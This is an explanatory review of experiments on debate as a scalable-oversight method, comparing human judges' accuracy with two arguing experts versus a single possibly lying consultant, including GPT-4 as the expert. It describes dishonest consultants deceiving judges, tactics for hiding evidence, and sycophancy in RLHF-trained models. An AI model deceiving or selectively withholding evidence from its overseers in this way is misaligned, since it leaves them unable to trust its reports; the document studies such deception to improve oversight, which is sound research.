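The questions, opening arguments and snippets came from the April experiment. The group looked for new freelance writers to rebut the arguments and invited 15 of 32 applicants to a paid trial. Fourteen finished it, each writing 15 counter-arguments about one story. Two graders scored the counter-arguments on how convincing they were, how useful their snippets were, and how clearly they addressed the opposing argument. The paper reports hiring 10 writers in its main text and 12 in its appendix, and doesn't explain the difference.

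For each question, a writer saw both options with their arguments and snippets, then wrote a reply to one of the two arguments. Writers were instructed to respond to that argument instead of making a new case for the other option. They could also attach new snippets.

Writers who defended a correct option earned 20 cents for every judge who chose it. Those who defended an incorrect option earned 75 cents for every judge who chose it or abstained, so they earned as much for creating doubt as for persuading. If 70% of judges chose the correct option, writers would earn an average of 14 cents per judge for honest counter-arguments and 22.5 cents for dishonest ones. The dishonest side's pay advantage was proportionally smaller than in April.

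The paper prints one randomly chosen debate, with slightly shortened snippets. It concerns a story in which an alien ship, run by a talking machine, carries off a group of people. The question is about the ship's main concern. The correct option is delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the incorrect option is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. In their opening arguments, both debaters quote the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The honest debater adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters, while the dishonest one claims that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

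In its counter-argument, the honest side quotes a new snippet, in which the machine says its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This gives the masters a motive unrelated to a bounty, and a second round should bring out evidence of this kind. The dishonest side accuses its opponent of hiding the masters' ill intent and quotes a phrase about rabbits in a snare. The ship may well be a trap, but that wouldn't show that its owners are bounty hunters. The honest side also overstates its case when it claims that the story never refers to the passengers as captives, because in one of its own snippets a passenger says that the aliens are "going to keep us". A careful judge should still choose the correct option, and could probably have done so after the opening arguments.

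Two people wrote each side's arguments in these debates. The people who wrote the opening arguments did so for an experiment without replies, so they had little reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. They also had no chance to answer the counter-arguments.

### The judges and their time

The group received 144 applications from would-be judges and rated 56 of them highly, based partly on two short writing samples. In one, applicants discussed whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and in the other, they wrote a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The group hired 32 people, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

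In a pilot, these 32 judges answered twice without the passage or a time limit, first after the opening round and again after the counter-arguments. They then had up to five minutes with the passage before answering a third time. The 16 who did best on this last judgement went on to the main experiment. Their median times in the pilot were 73 seconds for the opening round, 56 for the counter-arguments and 117 with the passage. A quarter of their judgements took longer than 101 seconds in the opening round, and a quarter took longer than 195 with the passage. Those two times add up to almost exactly five minutes, which became the limit for each judgement in the main experiment.

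In the main experiment, judges could read the passage from the start. They answered once after the opening round and again after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. They saw both arguments and snippets in the argument condition, but only snippets in the snippet condition. At the second judgement, the snippets included any new ones that the counter-argument writers had attached. The group left out a passage-only condition because the April experiment had already shown that snippets help.

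Judges in the two-turn experiment had up to five minutes with the passage, compared with 90 seconds in April, though Michael and colleagues later wrote that the limit was 90 seconds in both 2022 experiments. The difference matters because lack of time was the most obvious explanation for the April result. The paper gives no response times for the main experiment, so it is unclear how much of the five minutes judges used.

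Choosing judges by their accuracy with the passage favoured people who were good at finding the answer in a story themselves, and such people have less to gain from arguments. Still, Bowman had said single-turn debate would need extremely careful judges, and these were probably more careful than the April workers.

### When it paid to abstain

After the April experiment, Bowman wrote that his group had accepted that debate would fail on some questions. The group wanted to know whether it would fail gracefully, meaning that every debate would end in either a correct verdict or a draw. In the new experiment, judges could declare a draw by abstaining. They answered on a seven-position slider, with three levels of confidence in each option and abstention in the middle.

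The bonus depended on where the judge left the slider. Parrish and colleagues began with what they called the simple scheme, then switched to one that encouraged abstention. The amounts are in cents per judgement:

| Judge's answer | Simple scheme | Scheme encouraging abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, completely confident | +60 | +45 |
| Correct, moderately confident | +45 | +40 |
| Correct, slightly confident | +30 | +35 |
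| Abstains | +15 | +20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −5 | −17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −30 | −33 |
| Wrong, completely confident | −60 | −55 |

Suppose a judge is 65% sure of one option and moves the slider one notch towards it. Under the simple scheme, the expected bonus is 0.65 × 30 − 0.35 × 5, or 17.75 cents. Abstaining pays 15 cents, so the judge should answer. Under the other scheme, the expected bonus is 0.65 × 35 − 0.35 × 17, or 16.8 cents. Abstaining pays 20 cents, so the same judge should abstain.

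The researchers give the thresholds for answering as 60% and 75%, based on calculations in steps of five percentage points. The exact break-even points are slightly lower. Under the simple scheme, a judge with probability *p* of being right should answer when 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) exceeds 15, or when *p* is above about 57%. Under the scheme encouraging abstention, the threshold is about 71%.

Under the simple scheme, judges who were more than two thirds sure could also expect to earn the most by moving the slider all the way to one end. Complete confidence on the slider could therefore mean that a judge was only slightly more than two thirds sure, and a judge who was confidently wrong could have had good reason to take the risk.

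The group changed schemes because judges reported more confidence than it expected. Twenty-eight judges answered a survey after the pilot, and several said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. When the group introduced the new bonuses, it also told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly and assured them that frequent abstentions would not disqualify them. Judges also had more practice by the time they used the new scheme, so comparisons between schemes are less reliable than comparisons between judges with and without arguments under the same scheme.

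### Judges did no better with arguments

The full results are below, as percentages of judgements. The ratio is the number of correct answers for each incorrect one.

| Judgement | Payment scheme | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Simple | No | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| First | Simple | Yes | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
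| First | Encouraging abstention | No | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 4.6 |
| First | Encouraging abstention | Yes | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 4.5 |
| Second | Simple | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Second | Simple | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Second | Encouraging abstention | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| Second | Encouraging abstention | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 4.9 |

Because abstention rates vary, the clearest comparison is accuracy among judges who gave an answer. Under the simple scheme, accuracy in the opening round was about 81% without arguments (74.8 ÷ (74.8 + 17.1)) and about 78% with them (72.8 ÷ (72.8 + 20.4)). The figures were about the same at the second judgement. Under the scheme encouraging abstention, accuracy was about 82% in the opening round and about 83% at the second judgement, with or without arguments.

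With abstention encouraged, the share of correct verdicts rose between the two judgements from 60.6% to 64.7% in the argument condition and from 63.3% to 66.7% in the snippet condition, where judges never saw a counter-argument. The gains differ by only 0.7 points, so most of the improvement in the argument condition must have come from the extra snippets, the additional time with the passage, or the chance to think again, rather than the counter-arguments.

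The small drop under the simple scheme resembles the April result. If every abstaining judge had guessed and been right half the time, about 79% of all verdicts in the opening round would have been correct without arguments and 76% with them. In April, adding arguments to the snippets also lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The drop was similar even though this experiment used different judges and gave them more time, but it is not an independent replication because both experiments used the same opening arguments.

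Arguments also did little to help judges abstain instead of answering wrongly. Even under the new scheme, which encouraged abstention, judges gave the wrong answer 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. The scheme did reduce errors, but it reduced correct answers more. In the opening round without arguments, abstentions rose by 15 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 11.5 points and errors by only 3.4. If the judges would otherwise have performed as before, about three quarters of the answers they gave up would have been correct, so they were not very good at telling which of their answers were doubtful.

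Judges with arguments seem to have done this a little better. Their abstentions in the opening round rose by 19.3 points, while their correct answers fell by 12.2 points and their errors by 7.1. This suggests that a little under two thirds of the answers they gave up would have been correct. Seeing a case for each side might help people notice when they are unsure. The difference might also be chance, particularly since the statistical tests found no sign that the effect of arguments depended on the payment scheme.

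### What the statistical tests can rule out

Parrish and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions so that stable differences in skill between judges don't obscure the effects. The analysis had three two-level factors: whether judges saw arguments, whether it was their first or second judgement, and which payment scheme applied. A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all levels of the others. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another.

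With abstentions excluded, there were no significant main effects on accuracy and no significant interactions. When the researchers analysed all seven slider positions, only the payment scheme had a significant effect (*F*(1,12) = 13.2, *p* < 0.01). This is unsurprising, since the scheme was meant to change how people used the slider. Neither the arguments nor the second judgement had a detectable effect.

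The apparent harm from arguments under the simple payment scheme was not statistically significant. The paper acknowledges this when reporting the result, but also suggests that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake. The analysis found no such interaction between arguments and payment scheme. The results are compatible with this pattern but provide little evidence for it.

The results are also compatible with a modest benefit. The 12 in *F*(1,12) is normally one less than the number of people in this kind of analysis, which implies 13 judges instead of 16. The paper doesn't explain the difference or report how many questions or judgements the results cover. It also gives no confidence interval for the effect of arguments, so a reader can't tell exactly how large an effect the experiment might have missed.

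Averaged over the four pairs of figures in the table, accuracy among judges who answered was 1.7 points lower with arguments. As a rough illustration of the uncertainty, suppose the effect of arguments varied from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 13 judges, the standard error of the average would be 8 ÷ √13, or about 2.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend almost 5 points either way, from a loss of about 6.5 points to a gain of about 3.

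Even a gain of 3 points would matter, because judges had little room to improve. Without arguments, judges who answered were already right about 81% of the time, and Bowman puts the accuracy of people with unlimited reading time at about 90%. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't distinguish no benefit from one that closes a third of that gap.

### The quality of the counter-arguments

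Weak counter-arguments could have caused the null result, in which case it would not be evidence about debate. To check for this, the researchers also scored the counter-arguments when they reread the opening arguments for four passages, using the same ten-point scale. Honest counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and dishonest ones 7.1, and the averages for the opening arguments were also above 7. Two raters scored each item independently, and their scores typically differed by one to two points.

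The group also worried that some writers might have ignored the opposing argument and written a better opening argument instead, since writers earned their bonuses when judges chose their side, whether or not they had replied to it. The raters found that 90% of honest counter-arguments and 85% of dishonest ones clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

These checks make it unlikely that careless writing caused the result, but they are weaker evidence that the writing was useful to the judges. A score of 8 means a researcher who had read the whole story could think of little to improve, but a hurried judge could still find the same text confusing or unconvincing.

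In the pilot survey, many judges said they relied on snippets, more to rule an option out than to rule one in. Several said they chose the option with more detailed answers, much as the April judges had favoured longer arguments. Others said they looked for logical inconsistencies or for the argument that made the most sense.

### Factual and interpretive questions

While rating the arguments, the researchers noticed that the questions fell into two broad classes. One class was factual questions, where one option is clearly correct and the other is false. Honest writers built their case around the relevant lines of the story, while dishonest writers had to take facts out of context or lie. The researchers thought this put the dishonest side at a strong disadvantage.

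Interpretive questions ask about things like the mood of a story. Both options may be partly right, with one better or more complete. The opposing arguments seemed about equally convincing, and several raters thought some of these questions were debatable. The researchers suspected that such questions made reading comprehension an especially hard setting for debate.

If they are right, the overall averages could hide a real benefit. Arguments might help judges with factual questions and mislead them on interpretive ones, and the two effects could cancel out. But the paper doesn't report how many questions were of each type or how accurate judges were on each. Anyone with the data could test the idea by splitting the results by question type, preferably after having the questions labelled by people who hadn't seen the verdicts.

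Readers' earlier ratings of QuALITY also cast some doubt on the suspicion. New readers who checked a sample of the dataset for Pang and colleagues marked 98.5% of questions as answerable and unambiguous. Those readers had the full text and unlimited time, but no one was trying to talk them into a wrong answer. A question may seem clear to someone reading alone but become debatable when a skilled writer defends the second-best option. That would be a problem for debate itself, though if two interpretations are both partly correct, there may also be no definite right answer for the judge to find. Michael and colleagues, who used the same dataset in 2023, note that judging an arguable question depends on working out what its writer had in mind.

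### Is debate "not a helpful format"?

In their abstract, Parrish and colleagues conclude that debate "is not a helpful format" for answering reading comprehension questions. This is a fair summary of their result for the people they tested, but as a general claim it is broader than their evidence. They tested whether written arguments and one round of replies help people who already have several minutes to read the whole story and can see the evidence chosen by both sides, and they found no benefit.

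The experiment can't show whether the whole debate, including its evidence, is better than reading alone, because the group left out a passage-only condition. If the snippets count as part of the debate, the experiment only compares a complete debate with one without the explanations.

The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract and allows that debate might help in other settings, such as highly technical tasks. When Bowman announced the result, he said the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with so little time and discussion, and that it was looking for other settings.

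The experiment also doesn't show how debate works when the judge can't consult the source, which is closer to the situation the original proposal was meant for. The pilot tested this by having judges give their first two answers without the passage, some with arguments and snippets and some with snippets alone, but the paper reports only how long the judges took, not how often they were right.

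## The 2023 experiment with open-ended debates and questioning judges

In November 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University, again including Bowman, published an experiment with a freer kind of debate, which had no fixed number of rounds and let the judge question both debaters. Judges never saw the story. They picked the correct answer in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single expert. The work took nearly a year, starting with pilots in autumn 2022.

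### The people and the questions

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and three of those had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Michael (2024) recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the group hired half of the debate team. Competitive debaters often have to defend positions they don't hold, so they were probably better prepared to argue for wrong answers than the freelance writers in 2022.

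The researchers wanted both sides to debate as close to their best as possible. Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, so the researchers motivated them with separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. After each debate, everyone involved learned the correct answer and filled in a questionnaire about what had decided the outcome. The group also met regularly to go over debates that had ended in the wrong verdict.

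The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY and were all about science fiction stories. The researchers kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle the others with a single quotation. For the incorrect option, they used the one that readers with unlimited time had most often named as the best wrong answer.

### One debate, round by round

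The researchers printed transcripts of several sessions about a story called *The Cool War*. In it, a Russian spy named Pashkov and his American rival, Colonel James, have surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

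Before anyone argues, the judge states how likely each option seems. Here the judge gave each option 50%. The debaters can see the judge's probabilities throughout, so they know how far they need to shift the judge's view.

Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. This keeps either debater from framing the dispute first and forces the dishonest debater to commit to an account of the story before reading the honest one. A speech can have up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 can be quotations from the story. The software checks the quotations, highlights them and shows where in the story they come from, so the judge knows they are genuine.

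The honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with a cache of arms and had blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

The judge sees the speeches only after both debaters have finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay could give them away, a danger Irving and Askell had warned about. The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, complaining incorrectly that the honest debater hadn't mentioned arms. The judge then asked the honest debater what an ambulance mentioned in the evidence had to do with the plan, and whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole scene of the sale.

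From the second round on, the debaters speak one after the other, which makes the argument easier to follow. The honest debater pointed out that the evidence did mention arms, and quoted Pashkov giving his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat". The dishonest debater offered more lines from the sale as proof of an alliance against the United States. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60% for the correct answer, asked how the Cubans had been framed, and again requested the full scene.

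In the third round, the honest debater explained that the friendly conversation came before the arrests. A new quotation showed Pashkov leaving an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. The dishonest debater couldn't fit the whole scene into 250 characters but quoted the part where Pashkov slipped the invoice into his pocket. The judge's request had brought out evidence for the other side. The judge could then accept a small penalty for another round or submit a final verdict, and chose to stop, giving the correct answer a 99% probability.

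The researchers chose this question because debate had succeeded on it and a human consultant had misled the judge, so the debate is not typical. But it shows that the judge could correct a misunderstanding and the debaters could respond to the judge's actual doubts, which the two-turn format did not allow.

### How the score works

The judge's score is

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to go on. The published averages fit a count in which the opening round costs 0.05 like any other. The judge in the example therefore scored log₂(0.99) − 0.15, or about −0.16. Had the judge been equally confident in the wrong answer, the score would have been log₂(0.01) − 0.15, or about −6.79. Giving each option 50% and stopping before the debate begins scores log₂(0.5), which is exactly −1.

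Scores can't be higher than zero, and the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Judges maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Leaving the round penalty aside, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.88, while reporting 99% gives about −2.00. In general, a judge who believes the probabilities are *q* but reports *p* lowers their expected score by Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*), which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The simple payment scheme in the two-turn experiment did not make honest reporting the best strategy.

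The round penalty preserves the expertise gap between debaters and judges. With unlimited rounds and no penalty, the debaters could eventually quote the entire story, and the experiment would only show that people can answer questions about a text they have read. The penalty of 0.05 is small enough that a careful judge should usually continue if there is anything left to learn. A judge who is 90% sure expects a score of about −0.47 before penalties, and one who is 92% sure expects about −0.40, so a round that adds those two points of certainty improves the expected score by more than the penalty. Judges often stopped sooner, perhaps because reading another round took effort.

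A debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gives to that debater's answer. The score includes no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise argue badly to end the debate sooner.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues instead asked judges only to work out which option the question writer had marked as correct, because an honest debater might misread the story and say something false by mistake. Judges still usually turned sharply against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

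### The pilots without questions

The researchers had first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. The debaters couldn't tell whether they had dealt with a point to the judge's satisfaction, and an opponent could lure them into arguing it again. Judges were sometimes confused about something basic in the story, and the debaters didn't know to clear it up.

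These debates also often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case was. The researchers suggest that this was the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how something looks to a person who doesn't know what you know. For example, a debater who has read all of *The Cool War* knows that Pashkov framed the Cubans, and may not realise that the judge is still wondering why an ambulance matters.

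The researchers took part in these pilots themselves and report no accuracy figures for them. The pilots make it plausible that questions helped, but the main experiment always allowed questions, so it doesn't measure how much. The pilots also influenced other rules, such as the character limit. Debaters often left part of a longer limit unused, but a shorter one sometimes prevented them from making a complete argument.

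### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a protocol with a single expert, as their baseline. The judge sees the same question and both options, but doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the correct one. The judge and consultant take turns, and the judge again decides when to stop. A consultant can write 1,500 characters per speech and quote 500, twice a debater's allowance, so a round of consultancy can contain as much argument and evidence as a round of debate.

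In the eleven-round consultancy about *The Cool War*, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. The consultant retold the plot at length, admitted that the story was confusing, and kept returning to Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States. The judge asked what evidence a defender of the other option would use. The consultant replied that the Cubans had been arrested with arms and that someone might try to "spin" this, but left out the planted invoice. An earlier speech had included Pashkov pocketing the invoice, but the judge never learned where it ended up, so had no reason to notice this detail. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help.

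This judge ended up assigning 60% to the wrong answer and still suspected that the consultant was hiding something. The score was log₂(0.4) − 0.55, or about −1.87, much worse than the −1 the judge would have received by assigning 50% to each option and stopping at the start.

Persistent questioning could work, however. Another consultant had to argue that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person physically altered to live on another planet, was superhuman powers. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The judge noticed from the position numbers that the quotations had gaps between them and demanded the missing words. The consultant supplied the text on either side of one gap but skipped the middle. The judge insisted, and the missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a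 90% probability. The researchers describe this outcome as unusual.

The participants shared such tactics in their feedback sessions. They advised judges to ask for evidence against the other option, because a consultant asked for evidence in its favour can say there is none. They also suggested presenting the consultant with a complete alternative account of the story and seeing how they tried to disprove it. They advised dishonest consultants to appear cooperative, particularly once the judge became suspicious.

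### Why it is a worst case

The researchers designed consultancy to be, in Michael's words, a "stand in for RLHF". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common method of training AI models on people's ratings of their outputs. In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge deals with a single expert who may not be telling the truth.

Consultancy is a worst case because a dishonest consultant deliberately tries to deceive the judge. A model trained with RLHF may mislead people less systematically, for instance through sycophancy (telling them what they seem to want to hear). The consultant also defends the wrong answer exactly half of the time, while a real model might be right much more often. The even split gives judges the same 50% starting point as in debate, so the two accuracy figures can be compared.

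In another respect, consultancy is more favourable to the judge than ordinary RLHF. Someone rating a model's answer in RLHF often sees only the finished text, but a consultancy judge can ask questions for as long as they like, which makes consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. "Worst case" therefore describes only the consultant's motives.

### Accuracy and length

The researchers ran both protocols with human experts and again with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, in the experts' place. People judged every session. The 413 sessions were divided as follows:

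| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters | Calibration error, in points | Average judge score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 17 | −1.16 |

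With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a difference that narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance. If guessing gives 50% and the ceiling is the researchers' estimate of about 92.5%, judges closed 80% of the gap between them in human debates and about 56% in human consultancies. The 84% accuracy in human debates isn't comparable to the roughly 81% that judges without arguments reached in the two-turn experiment, because those judges could search the story themselves.

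Judges' accuracy varied a lot. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the overall accuracy as "good but not perfect" and suggests that after such an intensive effort there may be few easy improvements left on QuALITY. The joint paper, however, argues that better training for judges could prevent many of the remaining errors.

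Judges reached their verdicts after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Consultants also quoted more in each round. The researchers suggest this is because judges have little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent could have attacked it but didn't, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it.

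The researchers also describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. Measured in characters, debates were only about 11% shorter. Debaters together wrote about 1,319 characters per round and consultants about 1,004, so an average debate contained roughly 3,560 characters of argument and an average consultancy roughly 4,020. The number of rounds still matters because each one adds waiting time and another set of questions for the judge to write.

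### Confidence and the score for guessing

Only human debate scored better than −1, the score a judge would get by giving each option 50% and ending the session immediately. This seems odd, since judges in the other three conditions were right at least 74% of the time. The round penalty, which the researchers give as the reason, doesn't fully explain it, because an average of four rounds lowers the score by only 0.20. Without the penalty, the scores would be about −0.75 for human debate, −0.95 for AI consultancy, −1.01 for AI debate and −1.04 for human consultancy, so the last two would still be no better than guessing.

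Overconfidence explains the rest. A judge who always reported 74% confidence and was right 74% of the time would average about −0.83 before penalties. An equally accurate judge who always reported 95% would average about −1.18, because each mistake would lose more than four points. In human consultancy, the judges' confident errors cancelled out everything they gained from correct verdicts. This is a serious weakness for supervision because people may act on a confident verdict without checking it.

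Judges were better calibrated in human debate, with an average error of 11 points compared with 16 or 17 in the other conditions. In the probabilities they gave during the sessions, judges of human debates tended to be too cautious below 90% confidence, while judges of human consultancies were overconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every condition. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

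### Honest and dishonest consultants

The overall accuracy figure for consultancy combines sessions with honest and dishonest consultants. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time, so they were right 60% of the time. If the sessions were evenly divided, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only about 48 sessions of each kind.

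Judges did about as well with an honest consultant as with two debaters, or slightly better. The benefit of debate came from the cases in which the consultant lied. A dishonest debater won 16% of the time, compared with 40% for a dishonest consultant. This difference matters a lot if the judge's verdicts are to be used as a training signal, because a system rewarded for winning would gain much less by lying in a debate than in a consultation.

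The size of debate's 10-point advantage also depends on the rule that half of the consultants must lie. If judges behaved the same way regardless of how many consultants were honest, consultancy would match debate's 84% once consultants were honest about 86% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because judges would probably be more trusting if they knew that most consultants were honest, and would then accept more true answers and more lies.

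### GPT-4 as the expert

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate and consultancy produced similar accuracy, and the researchers found no significant difference between either of them and the human conditions. GPT-4 debated poorly even though it received the whole story, the rules and examples of earlier sessions between people. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human experts, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated how well debaters answered each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5.

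The debate about *The Cool War* lasted seven rounds. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted the line about disturbances near the United States in every speech, and the honest debater quoted it in five. The judge asked for more specific evidence, then for fuller quotations, and then gave up, calling the argument circular. The judge gave the correct answer a 60% probability at the start and 65% at the end. After penalties for seven rounds, the judge scored −0.97, lower than the −0.74 they would have scored by stopping at the start.

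GPT-4 was an even less convincing liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. The researchers suggest that clumsy lies expose a dishonest consultant, while nothing an honest consultant does fully removes the judge's doubt. The 13-point gap could also be due to chance, since there were fewer than 40 sessions of each kind. But the judges' advice supports the researchers' explanation. They recommended asking GPT-4 to summarize the full story or give its view of the other option, because its replies often gave away the correct answer.

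The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been a weaker dishonest consultant because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and that their own choice of prompt may also have weakened it. A later team at the university had similar trouble with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which debated programming questions for judges who couldn't code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped the project mainly because it couldn't get the models to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

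Michael and colleagues nevertheless infer a trend from comparing GPT-4 with human experts, who were more skilled. Judges' accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with humans, while in consultancy it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with humans. If this trend continued as AI systems improved, debate would become more useful and single experts more dangerous. But the trend rests on two kinds of expert that differ in much more than skill, because GPT-4's training discouraged it from lying, while a person can decide to lie well to climb a leaderboard.

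The AI results also come from a single 2023 model, gpt-4-32k. OpenAI scheduled it for shutdown on 6 June 2025, according to a notice quoted in *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Later experiments with stronger AI debaters, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), kept the protocol of hiding the story from the judge.

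## How strong the 2023 result is

Judges in the 2023 experiment beat guessing by too wide a margin for chance to plausibly explain. They were 84% accurate across 154 human debates, with a sampling error of about 6 points either way. The claim that matters for debate is the narrower one that an expert on each side made judges more accurate than a single expert did. That claim rests on the 10-point difference between human debate and human consultancy, for which Michael and colleagues report *p* = 0.04. If the two protocols were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this figure is below 5%.

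### Recalculating the difference

The number of wrong verdicts can be inferred from the percentages in the researchers' error analysis. Those for debate errors are all rounded multiples of 1/24, and those for consultancy errors are all rounded multiples of 1/25, so judges almost certainly got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong. That leaves 130 correct verdicts out of 154 debates and 71 out of 96 consultancies, which fits the published accuracies of 84% and 74%. These counts can be checked against the group's released archive, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023).

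The calculations that follow are a reconstruction from those counts, not the researchers' own. The two accuracy rates differ by 10.5 points before rounding. If there were no real difference, the best estimate of the shared accuracy would be 201 out of 250, or 80.4%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) ≈ 0.052

The observed difference is about 2.03 standard errors, which gives *p* ≈ 0.043, in line with the published value. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, so the data are compatible with an opponent who helps very little or one who eliminates most of the mistakes judges make with a single expert.

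*p* would have been about 0.059 with one more wrong verdict in the debates and about 0.030 with one more correct verdict. A continuity correction, a common adjustment for small counts, gives 0.063 without changing any verdicts. The number of debates is also slightly uncertain, because an appendix lists 155 human debates instead of 154. If the extra debate ended in a wrong verdict, *p* would be about 0.056.

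*P*-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are about equally strong evidence, but whether this result counts as "significant" at the 0.05 threshold depends on a single debate.

The sample was also so small that only a difference of about 10 points or more could reach significance. If the true benefit were 10 points, the experiment would have detected it only about half the time. If it were 5 points, any significant result in debate's favour would have been at least about double the true benefit. A repeat of the experiment would therefore probably find a smaller gap, even if debate does help.

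### Judges, stories and months

The simple test treats the 250 sessions as independent draws from one pool, and the researchers acknowledge that they weren't. Some judges were better than others, and the mix of judges differed between protocols. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the protocol and the skill of each judge together:

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β₁ₛ + *u*ⱼ + *u*ₛⱼ)

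The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. β₀ is the level for an average judge of human debates, and β₁ₛ is the shift for another condition *s*. The term *u*ⱼ is judge *j*'s general skill, and *u*ₛⱼ is how much better or worse that judge does in condition *s* in particular.

The estimate of β₀ was 1.8, and the shift for human consultancy was −0.7 (*p* = 0.0487). For an average judge, this is about 86% accuracy in debate (σ(1.8)) and 75% in consultancy (σ(1.1)). The gap is about as large as before, so differences in judges' skill probably don't explain it. But the model uses the same sessions as the simple test, so it is not independent evidence. The model also has no terms for the debaters, the consultants or the stories.

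The 154 human debates cover only about 54 stories, sometimes with more than one debate on the same question. If some stories are easier to judge than others, these debates contain less information than 154 independent ones would. To check for this, the researchers compared how much verdicts varied within a story and overall. If the story largely decided the outcome, verdicts would vary much less within a story than overall. But the two variances were similar, at 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall for debates, and 0.19 and 0.20 for consultancies.

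This is reassuring, but with two or three verdicts per story, the check could easily miss a dependence that is mild but still large enough to matter. If verdicts on the same story had a correlation of only 0.1, and the two protocols used different stories, *p* would rise to about 0.06.

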